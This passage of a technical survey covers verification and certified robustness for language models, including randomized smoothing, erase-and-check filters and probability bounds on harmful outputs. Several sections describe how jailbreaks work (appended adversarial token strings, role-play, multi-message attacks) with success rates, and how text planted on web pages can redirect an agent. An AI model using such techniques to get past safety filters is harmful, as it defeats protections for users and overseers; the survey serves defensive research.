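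Depth adds to the looseness, as it does in other networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, while spreading a verification over two GPUs. One of their methods splits the calculation between the GPUs, which cut the memory needed on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes in one test. To avoid constant communication between the GPUs, it uses plain intervals for some intermediate bounds. This made practically no difference on a two-layer network, but the lower bound was off by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network of the same width, and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. The bounds were still true, but bounds that loose may be vacuous.

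Their other method splits only the storage of the weights. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide, fully connected networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used it to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers. Neither method tightens the bounds, and the tests did not include language models. Storing the weights may not be the main difficulty, because in branch and bound the adjustable slopes for each neuron took up more memory than the weights.

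### What researchers have proved about language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16. Even so, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Most proofs about language models concern individual parts of a model.

Zhang and colleagues studied attention heads in GPT-2's first layer. Earlier interpretability work had identified two of them as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. For 60 sentences in which a name appears twice, the researchers tried to prove that slightly changing every number in the tokens' embeddings would not change which token receives the most attention.

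For changes of up to 0.0005, they proved this in all 60 sentences for one head but in only one sentence for the other, a real difference between two heads that researchers had put in the same category. For changes of up to 0.002, they couldn't prove it for either head. The result is also narrow, because it concerns only where a head in the first layer attends, and the model's final output could still change.

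Their method can also cover later layers and the whole model, but there it uses the approximation error measured at sampled points instead of a proved limit. For the whole of GPT-2, they double the measured error. They describe all their results as sound, and attacks found no contradiction in 450 test cases. But the error at an untested point could exceed this estimate, so these results are evidence for a bound, not proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, while attacks failed to find a violation in 91%. It took about 45 minutes per input.

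Another approach is to change the model until parts of it are easy to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed the normalization steps from a model of GPT-2's size and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs. A solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, could then verify a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, over a stated set of 1,280 prompts. A computer could run all of these prompts directly, so the solver is more useful for checking claims about the circuit, such as whether it needs each of its connections. The paper doesn't claim to verify the whole model.

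Agarwal and colleagues go further and replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that computer scientists already have methods to verify. Their construction handles a one-layer transformer, which the automaton only approximates. The construction starts from a table of the model's outputs, with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, strings of up to two tokens already require about 2.5 billion rows, so the number of possible inputs is still an obstacle.

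### "Harmless" has no formula

All of these proofs concern properties that can be written as equations and inequalities, such as "this score stays above that one", because verifiers need conditions of this kind. "The answer is harmless" is not such a condition, because harm depends on the reader's purpose and on what happens afterwards, and neither is a number in the network. For example, the same instructions for opening a lock can be harmless when given to a locksmith's apprentice and harmful when given to a burglar.

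One way around this is to evaluate the output with a second network and verify the two networks together. In a driving example from VNN-COMP, a generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Verifiers check whether the estimate stays close to the request. This specification is precise, and α,β-CROWN proved it for 8 of 21 problems. But the proof shows only that the two networks agree. If the second network misestimates the distance in an image, the verifier will not detect the error.

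A language model with a harm classifier as its judge would have the same weakness. The proof would show that the classifier never flags the model's output, but someone would still have to show that the classifier recognizes harm. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove this for guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's prompts or answers. They had no formula for harm, so they used 10,000 toxic texts to define it by example.

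They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a transformer turns the text into a single list of numbers *x*. The classification head then multiplies these by weights *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags a text as toxic if the score is above a threshold.

Kezins and colleagues drew a box around the 10,000 lists of numbers that the toxic texts produced, and asked whether the classifier would flag every point in the box. This is easy to answer exactly. If each number *x*ᵢ lies between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, the lowest possible sum is

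*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*.

Since a higher sum always means a higher score, the whole box passes if this one point passes. The calculation is fast even for a model with 8 billion parameters, because it covers only the last step and skips the transformer.

No classifier passed, because every box contained points that the classifier would not flag, even when the team used several smaller boxes instead of one. The team then tried a probabilistic version, which models the toxic texts as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters instead of a box. With a threshold chosen to balance missed toxic texts against false alarms, the certified share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a more cautious threshold. These percentages assume that toxic texts follow the fitted clusters, which nobody has proved.

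### A region of embedding space is not a set of sentences

The failed boxes don't show that any toxic text gets past the classifiers. The lowest-scoring point combines the most damaging value of every number, and there may be no text that produces this combination. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn such a point back into a prompt. The GPT-2 box also contained roughly half of the harmless texts in a separate test, so some low scores inside it are correct.

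The boxes also leave out many toxic texts. When the team drew the Llama box around 9,900 toxic texts and tested it on 100 others, only 23 were inside it. The team attributes this to how widely Llama's representations of harm are spread, but the number of dimensions explains much of it. In any given dimension, the chance that a new text falls outside the range of the 9,900 others is about 2 in 9,900. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. If these were independent, 56% of new toxic texts would fall outside the range in at least one dimension, and so outside the box. The GPT-2 box, which has far fewer dimensions, contained 83 of the 100.

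The contest's small text classifiers raise the same difficulty. One has to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose. For each question, the problem set defines a box around a group of generated rewordings, which a language model converted into lists of 30 numbers. Across this classifier and a similar one for medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier handles the whole box correctly in 418 cases and found a counterexample in 662.

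A proof for one of these boxes covers every rewording used to build it, but running the classifier on those sentences would have shown the same thing. The proof adds a guarantee for all other sentences whose numbers fall inside the box, and nobody has a list of those. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence.

Small regions around a single sentence avoid some of these problems but may contain no other sentence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 amount to 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Their certificates cover infinitely many points in embedding space, but the original sentence is the only actual text among them.

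A region can also be built from real alternatives to a word. Ladner and Althoff describe enclosing the embeddings of all its listed synonyms in the smallest convex shape that contains them. Doing this for every word in a sentence gives a region that includes every combination of synonyms. For 20 words with five options each, a proof for the region would cover about 95 trillion sentences. Carrying such a region through the whole model is difficult because it also includes all the points between the synonyms.

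Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases, so even a perfect verifier could not prove that the prediction always stays the same. Not every changed prediction is a fault, since a slightly different sentence may call for a different next word. Someone would have to specify which changes in the prediction are acceptable.

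### Do tight proofs need an explanation?

Gross and colleagues' experiment with tiny transformers that output the largest of four numbers suggests that understanding a model can make up for some of the missing computing power. Suppose a prover knows that one block of weights mainly measures how large a number is. The prover can then treat the block as a simple formula plus a small remainder, and only has to bound the remainder instead of the worst combination of many separate effects. Even with a good explanation, remainders with no visible pattern add up across the network, which Gross and colleagues name as a key challenge.

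The proof is valid even if the explanation is wrong. Anything the explanation misses makes the remainder larger and the bound looser. This is useful because explanations of language models are often unreliable. Many come from a stand-in network, a simpler network that imitates one part of the model and whose internal features have readable labels. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the features for a sentence refer to growing a pathogen culture, but after a small rewording with the same meaning, they refer to workplace culture.

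They also calculated how far the stand-ins can differ from the real computation in GPT-2. For one common type of stand-in, they proved that each number in layer 1 differs by less than 1, a limit about as large as the change in the model's own values when someone replaces words with synonyms. The limits were much larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so looseness in the verifier doesn't fully explain the increase.

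Retraining a stand-in for layer 6 with bounds in its training objective reduced the proved limit by about 90%. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three were certain to remain among the strongest after a change of wording. Ladner and Althoff think this is probably because GPT-2 itself is not very robust. They calculate a new region at each layer from the internal values that altered sentences produce, instead of carrying one region through from the input, so their bounds don't combine into a proof about the whole model.

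This doesn't prove that a person has to understand a model before anyone can verify it, because Gross and colleagues studied only one toy task and designed their proofs by hand. A program might find patterns in the weights that no human would recognize, and use them to write a proof that another program could check. It would still have to find enough structure to keep the remainders small, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a large model has it. Certified training and replacing attention heads with programs create such structure on purpose, but not in a finished model.

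## Can a system be certified against every small change to a prompt?

A system can be certified against some kinds of small change to a prompt, even when its model is far too large for today's verifiers. The method wraps the model in a procedure whose result provably stays the same under those changes, without proving anything about the model's weights.

The best-known procedure is randomized smoothing. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs a classifier on each and returns the most common answer. Two similar inputs produce many of the same altered copies, so the classifier's answer counts for them can't differ by much. If the most common answer for the original input leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to that input can alter the result. This proved guarantee is called a certificate, and the stated set of altered inputs it covers is called its perturbation set.

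Smoothing uses only the classifier's answers. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a sound checker limited to queries must, in the worst case, try practically every input. Smoothing avoids this because it changes the system, so the certificate describes the vote and not the classifier on its own. It also accepts a small chance of error, because it estimates the vote from a random sample of copies. Whoever deploys the system has to run the whole vote for every input, which adds computation.

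### Noise for images, gaps for text

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the standard version for images in 2019. It adds a random number to every color value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose a share *p* of the noisy copies gets the winning label. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, restate the result: if an attacker changes the image by a total of δ, the share is still at least

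Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − δ/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below *z*. The winning label therefore keeps its majority as long as

δ < σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The total change δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The formula holds even for the worst classifier that fits the observed vote, which divides the noisy images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change.

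For example, a small photo might have 3,072 color values between 0 and 1. With noise of σ = 0.25 and a vote of 95%, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. Changing every value by one brightness step (1/255) gives a δ of 0.22, so the certificate covers all such changes. Changes of this kind were hard for verifiers to certify on small vision transformers. But the classifier has to recognize photos under noise of about 64 brightness steps per value.

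Nobody can add 0.25 to a word, so methods for text hide words instead. Each altered copy keeps *k* randomly chosen tokens out of *n* and masks the rest. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* tokens. If a copy keeps none of the replaced tokens, it is the same for the original and the attacked prompt, and the classifier gives the same answer. The share of such copies is

ρ = C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

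where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. At worst, the attacker flips the answer on all the other copies. A vote of *p* on the original prompt therefore can't fall below *p* − (1 − ρ).

With 100 tokens, of which each copy keeps 10, and 5 replacements,

ρ = (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.584.

With 5 replacements, the attacker affects 41.6% of the copies, so a 95% vote stays at 53.4% or more, still a majority. With 6, the attacker affects 47.8%, and the guaranteed share of the vote drops to 47.2%. The certificate then fails, although there may be no attack that works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the certificate for 5 replacements covers about 2 × 10³¹ different prompts.

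Keeping fewer tokens in each copy makes it possible to certify against more replacements but gives the classifier less information. If each copy keeps only 5 of the 100 tokens, a unanimous vote can withstand 12 replacements, compared with 6 when it keeps 10. If each copy keeps 50 or more, even a unanimous vote cannot be certified against one replacement, because the replaced token appears in at least half of the copies.

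Earlier text certificates covered only attackers who choose replacements from a list of synonyms. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) allowed replacements with any word. This matters for safety because someone trying to get past a filter has no reason to keep the wording natural.

### Erase-and-check

Much of the work on language models concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. One kind adds a string of odd-looking tokens, found by an automatic search, to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites success rates of up to 84% for such strings, which can be as short as 20 tokens. The paper's defense, erase-and-check, was the first with a certificate against this kind of attack.

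Erase-and-check needs a safety filter, a classifier that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless. To protect against up to *d* tokens added at the end, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d*. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

If an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is exactly the original prompt. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must also block the attacked version, whatever tokens the attacker chose. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unmodified harmful prompts, which researchers can measure without running any attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the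 team had trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful prompts in its test set.

The same argument works for a block of tokens inserted anywhere, or for tokens scattered through the prompt, if the procedure erases every block or every combination up to the limit. The number of checks then grows quickly. For an input of 100 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20:

| Where the added tokens may be | Growth in checks | Checks needed |
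|---|---|---|
| At the end | *d* | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | *nd* | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | *n*ᵈ | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues used one data-center GPU to measure the running time on harmless prompts that averaged about 14 tokens. With DistilBERT as the filter, protection against a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Protection against scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds for up to four tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

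More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. "How can I kill my neighbor's weeds?" is harmless, but erasing its last few tokens can leave "How can I kill my neighbor", which looks harmful. Including shortened versions of harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training reduced this problem. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it correctly labeled 98% of harmless prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2.

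Erase-and-check can certify long additions because it labels a prompt harmful if even one shortened version is flagged. If it required a majority to be flagged, as smoothing does, it could not certify more than *d*/2 added tokens. But because one flag is enough, it offers no protection against someone making a harmless prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that a user would have no reason to do this, which is reasonable for a chatbot, but someone might put text that triggers a flag on a web page to stop an agent from doing its job.

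One shortcut the team tried, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions, caught over 90% of attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds. It provides no certificate, because it may skip the one version that matters.

### How small the certified changes are

Erase-and-check covers added tokens but not replaced ones, and later work has largely returned to smoothing to cover both. In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) first tested four defenses without randomness against an attacker who has the model's weights. The defenses included a filter for improbable text and added safety reminders, and they were tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the attacker added 20 tokens, three of the defenses stopped 0% of attacks on every model, and the fourth stopped at most 2%.

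Defenses with randomness stopped 62–88% of the same attacks. Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of robustness, because randomness makes it harder for the search to find an attack even if one exists. They also note that the defenses without randomness can still be useful, since most attackers know much less about the system. The tests show only what the attacks they found can achieve, so a proof is needed to set an upper limit on what any attack could achieve.

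The proof works for any way of randomly altering a prompt, and treats the worst case as a fractional knapsack problem. Each possible altered copy is an item whose weight is the probability of getting it from the original prompt and whose value is the probability of getting it from the attacked prompt. If the filter flags a share *p* of the original's copies, the worst filter consistent with this flags a set of copies whose weights add up to *p* and whose total value is as small as possible. The standard way to find that set is to sort the copies by value divided by weight and pack those with the lowest ratio first.

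For example, suppose the system masks each token independently with probability β, and the attacker replaces *d* tokens. A copy in which an original token is still visible at one of those positions can't come from the attacked prompt, so its value is 0. These copies have a total weight of 1 − β*ᵈ*, and the worst filter flags them first. All other copies are equally likely under both prompts. The flagged share for the attacked prompt is therefore at least

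*p* − (1 − β*ᵈ*),

the same form as the bound for keeping *k* of *n* tokens. No one can prove a better bound knowing only *p*. Replacing tokens at random instead of masking them does at least as well, but with a large vocabulary the difference almost disappears.

Chen and colleagues applied this to a standard set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the filter and β = 0.1. On average, they could certify against 2.02 replaced tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with masking. With Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, they could certify against about one.

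These certificates give a weaker guarantee than a majority vote would. With β = 0.1, the system masks both of two replaced tokens in only 1% of copies. If the filter flags 99.5% of the original prompt's copies, the guarantee is only that it flags at least 0.5% of the attacked prompt's copies. The system must therefore block a prompt even when the filter flags a tiny share of its copies, and at that rate it would need about 600 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing one flag. This works only if the filter almost never flags harmless text. Chen and colleagues' filter had no false alarms on several sets of normal requests.

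A better model wouldn't increase the certified size by much. Changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", and a good filter should then change its answer, so the correct certified size for that request is zero. Chen and colleagues put the ceiling for their set of requests at 2.12 tokens, using human judgment as the benchmark, and GPT-4o is already close to it. On longer requests, the gap between the certified size and the ceiling can be wider.

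Additions at the end are easier to certify because the original request stays intact. The average certified length was 6.41 tokens with random replacement at β = 0.25. The paper's abstract gives this figure for GPT-4o, but its results list it under Llama-3-8B. It is well short of the 20 tokens that attacks typically add. Erase-and-check can cover all 20 with 21 checks.

### Newer certificates, and some that do not hold

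A more precise description of the attacker's changes can make smoothing more useful. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, an ICML paper, accounts for both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move. Its certificate can therefore distinguish a swap for a near-synonym from a swap for an unrelated word, which a certificate based only on token count cannot do. The method keeps a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. To handle text added at the end, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens in advance, so the added text replaces them and the length stays fixed.

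Delattre and colleagues certify text and images together, because a caption and a picture that are each harmless can be harmful in combination. They prove that separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee the joint decision, since an attack can stay within both limits and still change that decision. Their method calculates a single worst case for changes to both.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) make copies of a prompt with random words replaced by similar ones, discard copies whose meaning has drifted and take a vote among the model's answers to the rest. In tests on GPT-3.5 with 1,000 copies per input, the average certified change was 1.58 words for judging the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for sorting news articles by topic and 1.16 for math problems. They also tested the method against attacks, but these certificates don't cover jailbreaks.

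CluCERT's certificates also depend on a shortcut. The proof includes a factor for how often an edit changes the answer when it affects a copy. This factor should reflect the worst possible edit, but Wang and colleagues estimate it from the vote on the original input, assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether an edit affects the copy. An attacker would look for edits that violate this assumption. The certified size also applies only to a shortened input, made up of words that a language model picks as important, and an edit to the full text could change which words it picks.

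The largest reported certificates don't follow from the proof behind them. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests with many tokens missing. They report an average certified size of 14.6 tokens when certifying with 100,000 copies of a prompt, each keeping 70% of its tokens. But a single replaced token would appear in 70% of those copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote among them.

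The error is that the theorem states a weaker condition than its proof requires. The proof requires the winner's lead over the runner-up to exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires only 1 − 2ρ. With 70% of tokens kept and one replacement, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 140% of the vote, which is impossible. Under the proof's condition, keeping 70% or 50% of the tokens certifies no replacements. Keeping 30% certifies at most one, while Cheng and colleagues report more than 22.

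The fine-tuning may still be useful. It is part of a defense that cut the success rate of one automatic attack from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests, though this is not a guarantee. The same experiments show why large certificates are hard to achieve. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 68% when given nine-tenths of the tokens and 34% when given one-tenth, while guessing would score about 25%. Filtering is easier than answering exam questions, but a filter also needs enough words to identify what a request is about.

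Some defenses are called guaranteed even though they don't define a perturbation set. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that scrambles copies of a prompt, repairs them and takes a vote on whether to refuse. Its theorem implies that if each copy of an attacked prompt has at least a 62% chance of leading to a refusal, there is at least a 95% chance that at least half of 100 copies will. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out a new attack that pushes the chance for a single copy below 62%.

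Most certificates cover a filter's yes-or-no decision, not the text a model writes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to written answers by using an oracle, an automatic check that sorts each answer into a category such as harmful or harmless. The result depends on a known limit on the oracle's error rate. The paper also shows that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough to certify changes almost as large. Chen and colleagues describe a similar approach but warn that their bound may be too loose to be practical for a model's full output.

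### Attacks that rewrite the whole prompt

The main objection to all these certificates is that attackers aren't limited to small edits. They can paraphrase a request, present it as role-play or spread it over several messages. The result may share hardly any words with a request that the filter would recognize. The certificates don't cover such prompts, so they remain valid even when the system fails to block them.

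In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts that read as ordinary text, mostly collected from public sources. An average of 13.33% succeeded without a defense and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether the procedure erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The prompts had no added string to remove, so erasing more text didn't reveal a request that the filter would recognize.

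Results varied widely between models. Without any defense, four models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. With erase-and-check, Granite's number fell to 43, but DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0 to 11. Erase-and-check only blocks prompts and can't make a model more willing to comply, so at least some of these differences probably come from randomness in the answers or from the test setup.

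SmoothLLM, a defense that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote, did no better. Its certificate holds only if an attack stops working once enough characters have changed, but a role-play scenario keeps its meaning despite a few typos. The average attack success rate was 15.17%, and Phi-4 complied with 38 prompts instead of 24.

Attacks spread over four messages succeeded in 42% of conversations on average, even with a monitor that reviewed the whole conversation after each message. Every model failed at least some of the time, including the four that had refused all the single prompts. The attacks weren't designed to get around a particular defense.

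Defenders of certificates can reply that blocking one class of attack is still worthwhile. Software can generate unlimited added strings, and a certificate covers even those that nobody has found yet. Pratap and colleagues' results suggest that this helps most when a model refuses every prompt in a set of public role-play prompts. Added strings may then be one of the easier ways to attack the model, so blocking them makes an attack harder. An attacker doesn't need added strings if the model already complies with more than half of the role-play prompts.

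Even then, the certificate covers only the harmful requests that the filter catches when there is no attack. Erase-and-check with Llama 2 guarantees nothing for the 8% that the filter misses. Attempts to verify guardrail classifiers from their weights have the same problem.

### How much of an agent's input this could cover

Small edits to a prompt make up a tiny share of all possible inputs. The certificate for 5 replacements in a 100-token prompt covers 2 × 10³¹ prompts, which is only about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁹ of all prompts of that length. It can still be useful, because most of the other prompts are gibberish that nobody would type. For an agent, a better measure is how much of the text it reads is close to a known original.

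The longest prompts in Kumar and colleagues' tests had 33 tokens. If an agent receives an instruction of that length and then reads 10,000 tokens of web pages, files and tool output, the instruction is about 0.3% of its input. Most of the rest is new text with no approved original to compare it with, so "at most five replaced tokens" has no clear meaning there. The share of input with an approved original would be larger for an agent that mainly rereads approved documents, and smaller for one that works for hours on the open web.

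Certifying against a larger set of changes doesn't solve this. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens, for example because one of the web pages is theirs. For a majority vote to withstand any replacement of those tokens, each copy could keep at most six tokens, which is too few for any filter to judge the whole text.

Erase-and-check has a different problem, which is false alarms on long documents. If an attacker hides a harmful request inside a long document, the added text is everything around the request. Finding the request means checking every passage of up to 33 tokens, about 330,000 in total. A small filter might make that many checks practical. But if the filter wrongly flagged one passage in a million, and these errors were independent, 28% of harmless documents would set off an alarm.

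Such a scan would also miss instructions that are harmful only because of where they come from. "Send the report to this address" is a normal request from the agent's user, but it may be an attempt at theft if it appears on a web page. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two cases, however large its certified radius, because the words are the same.

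## How tightly can a model's possible answers to one prompt be bounded?

One prompt can lead to an enormous number of answers, and a language model assigns each a probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The softmax function that produces the token probabilities never outputs exactly zero, so even a terrible answer has some chance of appearing unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. Without such a cutoff, nobody can prove that a violation will never happen, but it is possible to put an upper bound on its probability.

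Harmful answers that a model gives with small probability are easy to miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

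An automatic judge labeled these answers, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer even if the model never gave one. The lower result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, so the model probably did give harmful answers to most of the 74% of requests.

### What a run of clean samples proves

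The simplest way to limit the violation probability is to generate *n* independent answers and check each with an oracle. If the true probability is *p*, the chance that all *n* answers are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, sets the upper limit at the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If all 1,000 sampled answers are clean, the upper limit on the probability of an answer that isn't clean is about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the true probability were higher, 1,000 clean samples in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. For *n* clean samples the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of one in a million needs about 3 million.

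If *x* of the samples are violations, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *x* or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over *k* from 0 to *x*.

One violation in 1,000 samples gives an upper limit of 0.47% on the violation rate, and a matching formula gives a lower limit of 0.005%. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the upper limit for 1,000 samples with no violations from 0.30% to 0.37%.

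Srivastava used the same arithmetic for randomly chosen prompts. Here the prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from sampling the model's answer. The method needs no access to the weights, and it works for models of any size and answers of any length, but it requires many samples. A limit of one in a million may also be too high for a popular service. As Angell and colleagues point out, if each query had that probability of a harmful answer, a million queries a day would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

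### Following the most probable branches

Someone who can see a model's next-token probabilities can find the exact probability of a given answer, say 60%, with a few calculations instead of estimating it by sampling answers and counting. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) presents a verifier that adds up such probabilities until it has useful bounds on all possible answers.

BEAVER builds a tree whose root is the empty answer and whose branches each add a token. Running the model once on a partial answer, which is called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. The ends of the branches form the frontier. Some of them are complete answers that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are open. Expanding a branch only divides its probability among its continuations, so the probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1. This gives two bounds:

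- The violation probability is at least the total probability of the rejected answers.
- It is at most that total plus the probability of all open branches.

At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable open branch. If the branch is a complete answer, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER expands the branch with one forward pass.

Suppose a user asks a model for a door code, and the specification is that the answer must not contain the code, 4417. Assume each word is one token. An answer violates the specification as soon as it contains the code, because nothing the model writes afterwards can remove it.

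| Branch picked | Its probability | What happens | Bounds on violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 1.00 | Expands to "No" (0.80), "Sure" (0.15) and "4417" (0.05) | 0 to 1 |
| "No" | 0.80 | Answer ends here (0.60) or continues with "sorry" (0.20) | 0 to 1 |
| "No", complete | 0.60 | Accepted | 0 to 0.40 |
| "No sorry" | 0.20 | Answer ends here (0.18) or continues in other ways (0.02) | 0 to 0.40 |
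| "No sorry", complete | 0.18 | Accepted | 0 to 0.22 |
| "Sure" | 0.15 | Continues with "4417" (0.12) or in other ways (0.03) | 0 to 0.22 |
| "Sure 4417" | 0.12 | Rejected | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| "4417" | 0.05 | Rejected | 0.17 to 0.22 |

After four forward passes, the violation probability must be between 17% and 22%. The gap of 5 percentage points is the total probability of the open branches. The bounds in every earlier row are also true, so the user could have stopped at any of them.

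Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order requires fewer expansions. A continuation can never be more probable than the partial answer it extends. To resolve everything with a probability above a chosen tolerance, such as 0.1%, any verifier that builds the tree this way has to expand every partial answer above that tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. To save memory, BEAVER also drops very unlikely tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain valid.

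The bounds assume that the probabilities are exact. Wadhwa and colleagues mention small differences between runs in the numbers their software returned, so BEAVER shares the rounding problem of other verifiers. It also covers only the model's unmodified probabilities, which many services adjust to make answers more or less varied.

### Results on five models

The team tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts each. Depending on the task, a violation meant revealing email addresses from a public collection of company emails, writing insecure code or producing toxic text. Each request came with a system prompt designed to provoke a violation. Answers were limited to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others.

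A prompt was "risky" if the bounds proved that the violation probability was above 10%, "safe" if they proved that it was at most 10%, and "open" if they proved neither.

| Model | Email addresses (risky / safe / open) | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxic text (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
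| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Verification took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxic text and 3.5 seconds for email addresses, with 32 prompts running in parallel on one data-center GPU (two for the largest model). BEAVER can handle far larger models than verifiers that bound a network over a region of inputs, because it runs the model normally on individual prompts. The amount of computation it needs depends mostly on how many different answers are reasonably likely. Email addresses are short and leave little choice of wording, and only 6% of those cases remained unresolved, compared with 46% for code.

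"Safe" is a lenient label here. A prompt with a 10% chance of producing a violation would count as safe, but someone who submitted it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one violation.

Much tighter bounds are impractical for these tasks. For Qwen3-4B's code, the average gap between the bounds was 39% at a tolerance of 1%, 25% at 0.1% and 15% at 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in tolerance took about five times as many forward passes. If this trend continued, narrowing the gap to one in a million would take more than 10²¹ forward passes per prompt. Sampling three million random answers of 32 tokens would take only about 10⁸, so sampling is a far more efficient way to rule out rare violations if 95% confidence is enough.

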